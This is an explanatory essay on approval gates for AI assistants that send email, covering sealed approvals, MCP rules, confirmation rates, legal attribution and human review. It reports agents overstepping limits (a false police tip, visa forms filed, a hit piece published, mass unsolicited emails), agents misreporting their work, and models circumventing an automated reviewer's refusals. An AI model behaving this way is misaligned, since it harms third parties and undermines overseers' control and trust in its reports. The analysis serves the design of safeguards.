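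Browser actions are harder to gate than calls to an email function. An email call contains a recipient and a text that the gate can display, but a browser call may contain only an instruction to click at a certain point on the screen. The gate would have to determine from the page whether the click will send an email or close a menu. In OpenAI's sample code for developers whose agents operate a computer, the software that carries out the model's actions must apply the developer's permission rules, so each developer has to solve this problem.

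### Tying the approval to one message

Even a gate that covers every route can send something the user didn't approve. While Maria is reading the card, the assistant might correct a spelling mistake, add her flatmate to the recipients or attach a newer version of a file. A sound approval step prevents this by allowing one exact message to go out once:

```
message = frozen copy of account, recipients, subject, text, attachments
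seal    = hash(message)
show message to the user
if the user does not press Approve: stop
save approval with user, seal and time; mark it unused

when the assistant asks to send:
    if hash(what it wants to send) differs from seal:
        void the approval and start again
    if the approval is void, used or too old: stop
    mark the approval as used
    send message
    if the result is unclear: tell the user and do not retry
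```

The frozen copy has to contain everything that affects who receives what. That includes Bcc recipients, because they don't appear in the text, and the sending account, because Maria may not want her landlord to have her work address. Attachments need to be copies of the files rather than links to shared documents, which someone could edit after she approves the email.

The seal is a hash, a short string computed from the frozen message. Changing even a comma produces a different hash, so the software can detect any alteration by comparing hashes. The card must display the frozen message itself, because a description written by the model could leave something out. For example, the card might read "Confirm Thursday with landlord" while the email also agrees to a rent increase.

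Developers need particular care when sending saved drafts, because a program's request to send an existing Outlook draft contains the draft's ID but not its text. Microsoft sends whatever the draft contains at that moment, so an approval tied to the ID would still be valid if the assistant rewrote the email after the user approved it. The program can compare the draft with the seal just before sending, which leaves only a brief gap in which the draft could change. It can avoid the gap by sending the frozen copy as a new message.

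The software marks the approval as used before it sends the email, so if it crashes between the two steps, Maria's landlord may not get the email at all, but he will never get it twice. If it sent the email first, a crash could lead to a duplicate. For most emails, a missing message is better than a duplicate, as long as the software tells Maria that it doesn't know whether the email went out.

Some developers follow parts of this design. OpenWork Labs, which connects AI agents to Gmail and Outlook, documents a Gmail function that sends a draft unchanged from one selected account. It instructs agents never to retry automatically if the result is uncertain. OpenWork Labs' *Send an existing Outlook draft after explicit user confirmation* requires the request to include a "confirmSend" field set to "true". This field records Maria's consent if the gate adds it after she presses Approve, but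 not if the model can add it, because the model could write "true" without her approval.

EMILIA Protocol, a small software project, goes further by requiring a recent approval that matches the exact tool, user and inputs. A person's approval then covers one action and does not carry over to the rest of the session.

European banks already have to do something similar. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive of 2015 and the technical standards that supplement it, a customer authorising an online payment must see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code is valid only for that amount and payee. The rules exempt some payments, such as small ones. If Maria approves a payment of €900 to her landlord and malicious software on her laptop substitutes another account, the bank must reject the altered payment because her code does not cover the new account.

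The payment rules also let a customer authorise a batch of payments with one code, which covers the total amount and the specified payees. An assistant could likewise ask for one approval to send twenty invitations whose text can no longer change. But twenty emails may take half an hour to check, while an amount and a payee take a few seconds. The bank is also independent of the software Maria uses to pay, and it refuses any payment that doesn't match what she authorised. Gmail and Outlook check whether a program has permission to send, but not whether Maria approved the particular text, so the company that makes the assistant usually has to enforce the match itself.

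### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many assistants reach email and other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools. A server provides the tools, such as one that sends email. The application that Maria uses passes the model's calls to the server and returns the results. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), part of the standard's July 2026 edition, covers these calls.

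It recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. Applications should ask users to confirm sensitive operations. They should also show users a call's inputs before passing them to the server, so that private data doesn't leak by accident or through an attack. For an email, the inputs would include the recipient and the text, so an application that followed this advice would show Maria the message.

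All of these recommendations use the word SHOULD, which in technical standards means developers may depart from them for a good reason. MCP uses MUST, which marks a requirement, for other precautions, such as making servers validate inputs and limit how often a tool runs. It explicitly leaves the design of the user's interaction open, so an application can send emails without any approval and still comply with MCP.

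There is a reasonable case for this flexibility, since MCP also carries weather forecasts and database searches, and users would find it frustrating to confirm each one. But it means users can't assume that a product that supports MCP will ask before sending.

Applications MUST treat a tool's annotations, which describe how it behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This requirement helps because the maker of an email tool could otherwise label it harmless to get it through a gate without approval.

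MCP also lets a server pause a call and request more input. The server for an email service could use this to require its own confirmation before sending. The application collects the answer and resubmits the call with the answer attached. But an answer marked "accept" doesn't by itself show whether Maria pressed a button or the application answered for her.

Submitting the call again also risks duplicates. MCP does not directly enforce idempotency, the property that repeating a request has no further effect, according to May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency cited by the software company TinyFish. Developers therefore need their own safeguard, such as the "used" mark on an approval, to stop a repeated call from sending a second email.

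### Models trained to ask first

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask for confirmation before actions that affect the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. Training has an advantage in a browser, because a model that can read the page may recognise a Send button on a website its developers have never seen. But the model has to recognise each time that it should ask, and if it fails to, it can click Send without the user's confirmation.

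In OpenAI's July 2025 tests, the agent asked the user first in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI calls this an underestimate because the evaluation wrongly counted many cases as failures. Two versions of Operator, the company's earlier browser agent, had scored 90.8% and 92.1%, so the new agent was no clear improvement on this measure. Its rate was higher for critical actions. It asked before 99.9% of high-stakes communications and before 100.0% of financial transactions and changes to permissions, such as who can open a shared document.

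An agent that asks before sending 99.9% of high-stakes messages would send about 1,000 in every million without asking. The published percentage is rounded, so the number could be anywhere between 500 and 1,500. At 91.0%, the number would be 90,000, though OpenAI's comment implies that the true figure is lower.

The risk for one person adds up more slowly. If each message independently has a 0.1% chance of being sent without the assistant asking first, the chance of this happening at least once passes 50% after 693 messages. Someone who sends ten a day would get there in about ten weeks. Many of these messages would do no harm, since the user had probably asked for something similar. But real failures may not be independent, and could cluster in confusing situations, where asking would help most.

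The percentages also measure only whether the agent asks. If Maria says yes, the model sends the text itself, and without a separate check like the seal, nothing ensures that it is the text she approved.

OpenAI had users supervise ChatGPT agent on sensitive websites. When the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, Watch Mode switched on for the rest of the task. It paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI's earlier agent, Operator, also required users to watch it on certain high-risk websites, including email.

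Watch Mode gives Maria a chance to stop the agent before it clicks Send without being asked. It can detect that she has left, but not whether she is paying attention. If she stays and does nothing, the agent continues, much as at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts unless the person objects. She also has to watch a task that she wanted to hand over. OpenAI wrote at the time that it might revisit the feature as its other protections improved.

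By June 2026, OpenAI was putting more of its rule on when to ask for confirmation into written instructions. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a confirmation policy that the model receives as text and is trained to follow. OpenAI can update the policy quickly when it finds a problem, without retraining the model. Developers can also customise when the model asks, so the same model may ask before sending an email in one product but not in another.

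Written instructions can lose their effect during long tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI described incidents with a long-running model that had led the company to pause internal use of the model. It also reported that its models were worse at retaining instructions over long stretches of work. If Maria tells an agent at nine o'clock to check with her before it emails anyone, it may no longer do so by the afternoon.

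Tabbit's *OpenAI system card*, a summary by a browser company, gives the confirmation scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, as 0.98 for financial actions, 0.99 for high-risk actions and 0.93 for general ones. If these are the shares of cases in which the model requested confirmation, they are close to the 2025 results, though the score for financial actions is slightly lower. The tests may have changed since then, so the difference doesn't show that the models got worse.

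For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a different measure, namely how often an agent actually did something it shouldn't have. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately treacherous, with ambiguous instructions, files that were easy to confuse and complicated permissions, but each task had a safe way to finish. The company ran them with and without the confirmation policy, which users get by default. One type of failure was unauthorised communication with outsiders:

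| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.9% | 8.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy cut the rate by about a third for Sol and by half for Luna. Astra did better without the policy than any of the older models did with it, which suggests that most of its improvement came from training. The policy didn't reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

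The 2025 tests behind the 99.9% figure counted the times agents failed to ask, while the newer tests count bad outcomes on tasks designed to cause them, so comparing the results can't show whether agents now ask more often. The 1.4% shows that the best of these models still sometimes contacted outsiders without permission when the situation was confusing enough. Because the tasks were designed to cause such failures, it doesn't mean that Astra would send 14,000 unauthorised emails in a million ordinary ones.

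Attackers can create such situations on purpose. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, tried 1,810 prompt injections on Astra in coding, computer-use and tool-use tasks. An attacker given 15 attempts per scenario had an estimated 8.5% chance of success, down from 27.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks aimed to cause harms such as data theft and unauthorised payments, but an instruction to send an email without asking the user could work in the same way. Even if such an attack succeeded, a gate outside the model would still show Maria the email.

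OpenAI now combines instructions with checks outside the model. In ChatGPT Work, its workplace agent, and Codex, its coding agent, the company offers confirmation policies and automated review of tool calls that may be unsafe or unauthorised. In Codex, a second model reviews certain commands and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Such a reviewer might stop a dangerous email, but an email that passes review still lacks the user's consent, because the user hasn't seen it.

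Models also differ in what they do after a refusal. In one test, OpenAI started agents just after the automated reviewer had blocked an action. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by submitting a similar command again. In 0.3% it exploited a weakness in the testers' setup of the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the refusal. In a related test, where the obstacle was a warning or an "access denied" message from the environment, Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. If Maria declined a reply on an approval card, an agent that looks for workarounds might open her logged-in browser and try to send the reply from there.

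## Why do designers refuse to automate the last step?

An assistant that can write Maria's reply and put it in the reply box could usually press Send as well. Requiring her to send it herself adds at least one click, so the rule needs a justification. In 2025 and 2026, several AI agents sent or published text that no person had approved, and the consequences support some arguments for the rule better than others.

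### A false tip to the police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model left the name and contact fields empty, so the police could not have replied.

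No user wanted this tip; Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but Anthropic admitted that they "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of misbehaviour the company had found, and describes the cases' real-world impact as minimal.

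It was partly luck that the false tip Claude submitted did not reach a Philadelphia detective in July. The website's records marked it as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, ten weeks after it happened, and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable". If a detective had received the tip in July, he might have spent days on it or telephoned the victim's family before anyone at Anthropic knew it existed.

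A sender can correct a message after it arrives, but by then people may have read it and acted on it. Gmail's Undo Send holds an email for at most 30 seconds, and Microsoft's recall feature works only on messages to people in the same organisation. Developers themselves cite the difficulty of undoing a mistake. In its 2025 framework for building agents, Anthropic says people should keep control over how an agent pursues their goals, particularly before high-stakes decisions.

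If an assistant sends messages without waiting for the user, the user can repair any damage quickly only if the assistant accurately reports what it has done. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents with access to email and other tools, describes agents that said they had completed requests when they hadn't. One reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. Another switched off its own email program because it had no tool for deleting a message. A user who relied on such reports might not learn which emails they needed to apologize for.

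The argument from irreversibility is strong for police tips but weak for much of what people write. If the assistant wrongly tells the landlord that Thursday is fine, Maria can correct it in a second email a minute later, probably before the plumber has been booked. By itself, the argument justifies stopping for the user's approval only where a mistake is hard to correct, and someone has to decide in advance which messages those are. Anthropic's instructions used the word "destructive" to mark such cases, but a false lead in a murder case was still submitted. Stopping before every submission is a cruder rule, but it would have covered a form that nobody had thought about.

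An approval card would also have gone unanswered, because the model was producing tasks in bulk with no user at a screen. In that setting, the sensible design is to remove the model's means of submitting. Anthropic later did roughly this by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

### Who answers for a message nobody read

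In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project wanted a person who understood the code to vouch for any contribution made with AI, and the maintainers had set this easy task aside for newcomers.

The agent looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and published a blog post with his name in the title, accusing him of prejudice against AI and speculating that he felt threatened. It linked to the post in the public discussion of its proposal. It later published an apology, but many people had already read the attack. Shambaugh gave his own account in his post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, where he worried that employers, or the software they use to screen applicants, would find the accusations and treat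 them as true.

The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously. The operator denied requesting the attack or reading it before it appeared, and said they had supervised the agent very little. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking, and so declined something like a consent gate that the agent had offered.

Many designers want the sender to approve each message because someone will have to answer for it. A person who has read the words can explain, defend or apologise for them. After a program insulted Shambaugh, he had no such person to complain to for days, and the apology he received came from the program itself.

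However, people are often responsible for messages they haven't read. A company director is responsible for letters her secretary sends in her name, and nobody expects her to initial each one. People can delegate a task and remain responsible for it if they can predict roughly what the other person will do and are willing to bear the consequences. Shneiderman also tied responsibility to predictability. A secretary who had never written an abusive letter would be unlikely to write one because someone rejected her suggestion. The operator of MJ Rathbun apparently didn't expect the agent to react that way either. That unpredictability is the better reason for reading its messages before they are sent, though the reason becomes weaker as assistants become more reliable.

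Unlike a secretary, an AI agent has no job or reputation to lose, so all the blame for its mistakes must fall on a person or company. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the lower bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow that. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

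### When a program's act binds its user

American law settled part of this question before language models could write a usable email. The Uniform Law Commission drafted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) in 1999 as a model for the states. It covers contracts and other dealings that people agree to conduct electronically. Every state except New York has adopted it, and New York has its own statute. The federal E-SIGN Act followed in 2000.

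Both acts use the term "electronic agent" for a program that a person uses to start an action, or respond to an electronic message, without anyone reviewing it at the time. A program that automatically confirms orders for an online shop is a typical example. Under section 14 of UETA, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. A program and a person can also form one. According to the drafters' commentary, "the employer of a tool is responsible for the results" it produces.

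Suppose Maria and her landlord live in California, and she lets an agent handle her email. The landlord writes to propose raising her rent by $50 a month from January, and the agent replies that this is fine. Maria can't escape the agreement merely by showing that a program wrote the reply and that she never saw it. She may have other defences, such as that a lease needs more formality, or that the landlord knew he was dealing with a malfunctioning program.

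Under E-SIGN, a contract is no less valid for involving an electronic agent "so long as the action of any such electronic agent is legally attributable" to the person it would bind. This condition may matter more as agents improve. UETA likewise attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and allows any kind of evidence to show this. Attribution is easy for a shop's ordering system, which does what its owner programmed it to do. It is harder for an agent that ignored an instruction not to agree to anything, and neither act gives an explicit answer for that case.

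UETA lets people undo some mistakes, but it won't help Maria here because her own program made the mistake. Someone who makes an error while dealing with another party's program can avoid the result if the program offered no chance to prevent or correct the error, and if the person promptly reports it and keeps no benefit. Maria could use this rule if she typed 11 instead of 1 in an online shop that had no confirmation page, which gives the shop a reason to add a review step.

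Under these laws, an email doesn't need the user's approval to count legally as hers, so designers can't justify a consent gate by claiming that approval is what makes her responsible. But because she is likely to be bound either way, the laws strengthen the case for showing her what she would be bound to while she can still refuse. Approval also gives her a chance to notice if a prompt injection has changed what the assistant wrote, although a cleverly misleading draft may look normal to her.

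### What the people at the other end put up with

On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, received an email from "claude-opus-4.5@agentvillage.org" thanking him for decades of work. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the start of the email and Pike's furious public reply, in which he objected to being thanked for simpler software by machines that had cost trillions to build.

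The email came from AI Village, a project that gives AI agents open-ended goals and lets the public watch their screens. That day's goal was to do random acts of kindness. It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious* quotes AI Village as saying that the agents took this as an instruction to "send hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers". Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, also complained. The agents then began designing "consent-based frameworks" and a prototype that let people opt in to kindness.

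Adam Binksmith, a director of Sage, the organisation behind the project, acknowledged that Pike had had "a strong negative experience". According to Gizmodo, Binksmith defended the value of watching how agents pursue open-ended goals. That may well be worth studying, but the project negatively affected Pike, who hadn't volunteered to take part.

His email was a nuisance because no person had put any effort into sending it, though it was courteous and nobody has suggested that it contained a dangerous mistake. A human admirer who writes on Christmas morning gives up part of the morning, which is much of what makes the letter kind and also limits how many such letters there are. If an agent writes 1,000 emails overnight and each takes a minute to read, the readers lose almost 17 hours between them, while the sender spends no time at all. If the sender had to approve each email, at 20 seconds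 apiece, the job would take about five and a half hours, and most people would send fewer.

Institutions that invite the public to write to them are especially exposed to fake submissions, and they were before language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all websites alike. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office investigated and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

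A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of the fake comments. It had hired marketing firms to find people who would sign comments supporting the repeal of net neutrality rules, often in exchange for gift cards or entry into a prize draw. Nearly all of these firms made up the responses, putting real people's names and addresses on opinions they had never expressed or seen. Three of the firms later paid $4.4 million in penalties. On the other side, a 19-year-old student used software to file 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under invented names.

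The fake comments of 2017 contained a lot of repeated or recombined wording, which helped investigators find them. Language models remove that clue. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plan to change its Medicaid health insurance programme, and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments received. People he asked to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew them.

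In June 2025 the board of Southern California's South Coast Air Quality Management District rejected rules meant to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules through CiviClick, a campaigning platform that advertises its use of AI. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that when the agency's staff contacted a small sample of the named senders, at least three said they had not written the comments. Their replies show that an official who counts letters can no longer assume each one represents somebody who chose to write, but they don't establish how many of the 20,000 comments were sent without consent or whether the comments changed any votes.

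A consent gate in the writing software would have done little to prevent most of this. The marketing firms intended to deceive, and anyone with that aim will use a program without a gate. Requiring a human click doesn't guarantee restraint either, because people who stand to gain from sending the text will willingly press Send. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of the data-transfer tool curl, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026, after people who wanted the money submitted a flood of worthless AI-generated reports.

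Recipients can protect themselves more directly by limiting submissions, which works whether or not the sender's software asks for approval. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, found that one scientist had submitted more than 40 grant applications in a single round. Since September 2025 it has accepted at most six a year from each lead researcher.

The argument about burdens on recipients therefore applies best to floods of messages that nobody intended. Nobody at AI Village seems to have wanted hundreds of emails to go to famous programmers, and a person asked to approve the first few would probably have stopped the rest. The argument also gives a reason for the rule that doesn't depend on the user's interests. Maria might be delighted to let an agent write to every landlord in the city, but the landlords haven't agreed to be contacted.

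### Texts that need a person behind them

Anthropic told the US State Department in October 2026 that one of its testing models had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through a public form on the department's website. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) dates one application to May and 19 to August. The department processed none. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the applications were incomplete and that the model used the real website after practice environments failed to load.

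Fortune describes what is probably the same case, in which a model submitted the forms when it was supposed to stop first. Anthropic classes most of its incidents as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the visa applications led the White House's AI task force to take its first "action". The task force told AI companies that they must disclose and remedy such incidents, but set out no penalties for failing to.

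A visa application differs from an email about a plumber because its value depends on who submits it. US regulations require applicants to sign and submit the online form themselves, even if someone else helped fill it in. By signing, the applicant certifies that the answers are true, and a deliberate lie can bar her from the country. An assistant might fill in every box correctly from Maria's old emails, but it can't certify the answers, because it has no information about her past beyond those emails and faces no consequence if an answer is wrong.

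Lawyers work under a similar rule. In American federal courts, a lawyer must sign each filing, certifying that, to the best of his knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a proper basis. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research and drafted a filing that cited court decisions that did not exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed it without reading the decisions. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but found that the lawyers had abandoned their responsibilities, including by standing by the fake decisions after others questioned them.

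A person did take the last step in that case, and it didn't help. A rule that only a human may sign protects the court if the human does what they certify by signing. Otherwise, the rule only identifies whom to fine. That still has some value, because lawyers who know they will be fined have a reason to check what they sign.

### Laws that reward human review

California exempts AI-generated patient messages from a disclosure rule if a licensed or certified health care provider reads and reviews them first. The rule, AB 3030, has been in force since January 2025 and applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Unreviewed messages must carry a disclaimer that AI generated them and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay on display throughout a continuous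 online chat.

None of this applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Messages about administrative matters, such as appointments and bills, are also outside the law. The result depends on who does the reading:

| Message written by AI | Who reads it before it goes out | Disclaimer needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains a blood test result | Nobody | Yes |
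| Explains a blood test result | An unlicensed receptionist | Yes |
| Explains a blood test result | A licensed nurse | No |
| Reminds the patient of an appointment | Nobody | No |

The exemption makes sense if a nurse who reads the message and leaves it unchanged has effectively adopted it as her own advice. The patient then has a professional to rely on and, if necessary, to complain about. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to choose software with an approval step, because a disclaimer may make patients trust the message less.

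But AB 3030 doesn't specify how long a review must take, what the reviewer must compare the message with, or how the clinic should record the review. A nurse who approves forty messages between appointments could satisfy a careless manager, even if she has hardly read them. The patient sees no disclaimer whether or not she read the message carefully. Whether the law protects patients therefore depends on how well people check what they approve.

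The EU's AI Act contains a comparable exemption for publishers. Anyone who uses AI to generate text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. California's exemption relies on the nurse's professional licence to establish who is responsible for the text.

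### Users who want the whole job done

When Maria asks an assistant to arrange the plumber's visit, she wants a plumber on Thursday. A draft in a side panel is only a partial result, because she still has to come back, read it, copy it and send it, and do so again if the landlord suggests Friday. Someone with a hundred such errands may reasonably prefer an occasional clumsy email to a hundred interruptions. Maes made the same case in 1997, using the example of a car engine she was glad to leave to a mechanic.

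Refusing to automate the last step may also be disrespectful. Maria is an adult, and the email is hers. If she understands that the assistant may make mistakes and accepts the risk, a developer that still refuses to let her automate sending is substituting its judgement for hers. The rule is meant to protect her consent, but in this case it prevents her from giving it.

This objection is strong against making the rule absolute but much weaker against making it the default. A user can let the assistant send meeting confirmations automatically and still review everything else. But her permission covers only risks that are hers to take. The operator of MJ Rathbun was content to let the agent speak for itself, but Shambaugh, who was harmed, had no say. Neither did the police in Philadelphia, the visa officers or Rob Pike. A user's wish to delegate should usually prevail when a bad message would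 mostly harm her, but her willingness to accept the risk does little to justify automatic sending when the message would mostly harm someone else.

### When copying and clicking is the barrier

For some people, the last step is the hardest part of the task. Suppose Maria has very limited movement and controls her laptop with a single switch. A highlight moves from one item on the screen to the next, and she presses the switch when it reaches the one she wants. If each selection takes ten seconds on average, she can approve a reply on a card in ten seconds. With a side panel, she has to select Copy, the reply box, Paste and Send, which takes 40 seconds. Over 20 emails a day, that adds up to more than 13 minutes instead of a little over three.

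The objection is therefore far more serious for draft-only assistants that depend on copying than for approval-gated ones. It also applies to difficulties other than movement. Someone with dyslexia may use an assistant because reading and writing are slow, and a card that has to be read carefully brings that difficulty back. Software that reads the message aloud, starting with the recipient's name, would give them the same information in a form they can use.

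The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the international standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities, treat confirmation as a safeguard against mistakes. When a user makes a legal commitment or a payment, or changes stored data, the page must make the submission reversible, check the input for errors that the user can then correct, or let her review and confirm everything before it becomes final. According to the guidelines' explanatory notes, this helps people with reading disabilities, who may transpose letters and numbers, and people with motor disabilities, who may hit a key by mistake. An ordinary email probably falls outside this requirement, but people can make the same mistakes when writing one.

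The same guidelines restrict time limits because some people need longer to read and respond. An assistant that sends text unless the user objects within thirty seconds would therefore be hardest on the users whom automation is supposed to help, since anyone who needs forty seconds to reach the Cancel button could not stop the message.

A writing assistant can save users effort and still leave them in control. *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users with ALS* (2024), by Cai and colleagues, describes SpeakFaster, a system for people who type by looking at letters on a screen. The user enters little more than the first letter of each word, and a language model proposes full sentences that fit. Two users with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, wrote 29% to 60% faster than they had before. The size of the gain is uncertain with only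 two users, but it came from less typing, and the users still chose every sentence.

The visa rules suggest another answer for people who can't complete the final step themselves. If an applicant is physically unable to complete the form, a parent or guardian may sign for her, or another person with a legitimate interest if neither is available. Because a human signs in her place, someone can still be held responsible for the form's contents.

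### Does the rule mainly protect the company?

A more cynical explanation for the Approve button is that it lets developers blame users for mistakes. If the assistant invents a fact and Maria presses Send, its developer can point out that she could have checked it. OpenAI, for example, tells users in its terms of use to evaluate what its models produce, with human review where appropriate, before they use or share it.

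In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame despite having had little control. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) similarly criticized laws that let officials use unreliable software as long as a person makes the final decision. Green argued that people often can't provide the oversight those laws expect, and that requiring it makes the software look safer than it is.

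The charge is partly right. Maria's approval shifts very little responsibility between her and her landlord, since American law would probably hold her to the email whether or not she had read it. It could shift a lot between her and the company that made the assistant. If the agent had sent a false statement without asking, she could complain that the product did something she had never authorised. Once she has approved the exact words, she can only argue that the company should have made a better draft or a clearer card.

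Removing the gate would not necessarily make her better off. She would have a stronger claim against the company, but she would also be more likely to need it, and a lawsuit is worse for her than not sending the email. The objection does show that a company can't meet its own responsibility just by adding a button. It also has to keep the number of requests low enough for a person to read them. If it sends Maria two hundred approval cards a day, her clicks mostly don't show that she read them.

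Whether a company profits from a rule doesn't settle whether the rule is sound. Banks and their customers both benefit when customers check the payee before a transfer. A fairer test is whether the company still accepts blame for errors that an ordinary reader would miss, such as an invented figure in the fourth paragraph or a recipient's address that is wrong by one letter.

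## Do people catch mistakes before they approve?

An approval step protects Maria and her landlord only if she notices when a draft is wrong. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and many reported comparing AI output with other online sources. But in experiments where researchers plant a mistake and count how many people stop it, most people usually let it through, though some reviewers do much better.

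### Four faulty messages to patients

In 2025 Biro and colleagues published an experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* on doctors who use AI drafts to answer patients' messages. They gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with a drafted reply. The doctors could edit the drafts before "sending" them in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained serious errors.

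Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes the four flawed drafts in its report on the experiment, *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

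When 20 doctors reviewed four faulty AI drafts, at least 13 missed each error, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians. Only five noticed that a child needed urgent help. The average doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged.

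Some of the doctors who missed a mistake had edited the draft. For each faulty draft, at least 13 doctors missed the error but at most nine sent the text unchanged, so at least four must have changed something else. An assistant that measured how much of a draft the user had rewritten, as Wikipedia's translation tool does, might have counted those four as careful reviewers.

In a survey after the exercise, 95% of the doctors called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 80% said it reduced their mental workload. Three quarters thought the drafts were safe to use.

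With only 20 doctors and one example of each error, the experiment can't show which kinds of mistake are hardest to catch. All the doctors worked from AI drafts, so it also can't show how many would have given outdated vaccine advice or overlooked the clot without a draft. The doctors may have been less careful than usual because no real patient was waiting for an answer.

Drafts also contain errors that nobody planted. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which turn a consultation into a clinical note for the clinician to sign. An AI model searched the resulting 565 notes for possible errors, then that model and a second one tried to refute those that seemed important enough to pursue. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. This figure depends heavily on the reviewers' standard.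 When the researchers varied that standard on a sample of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. Two clinicians checked small samples of the surviving errors and upheld nearly all of those they checked.

### One dangerous command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can ask for permission before it runs a command on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a much larger test of how people respond to such requests. An outside research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because the command never ran.

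Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automated check in its "auto mode", where a language model reviews actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The company's figures allow a fuller comparison:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

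Requiring a tester's approval in addition to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands than the check did alone. Another 110 would have got past both.

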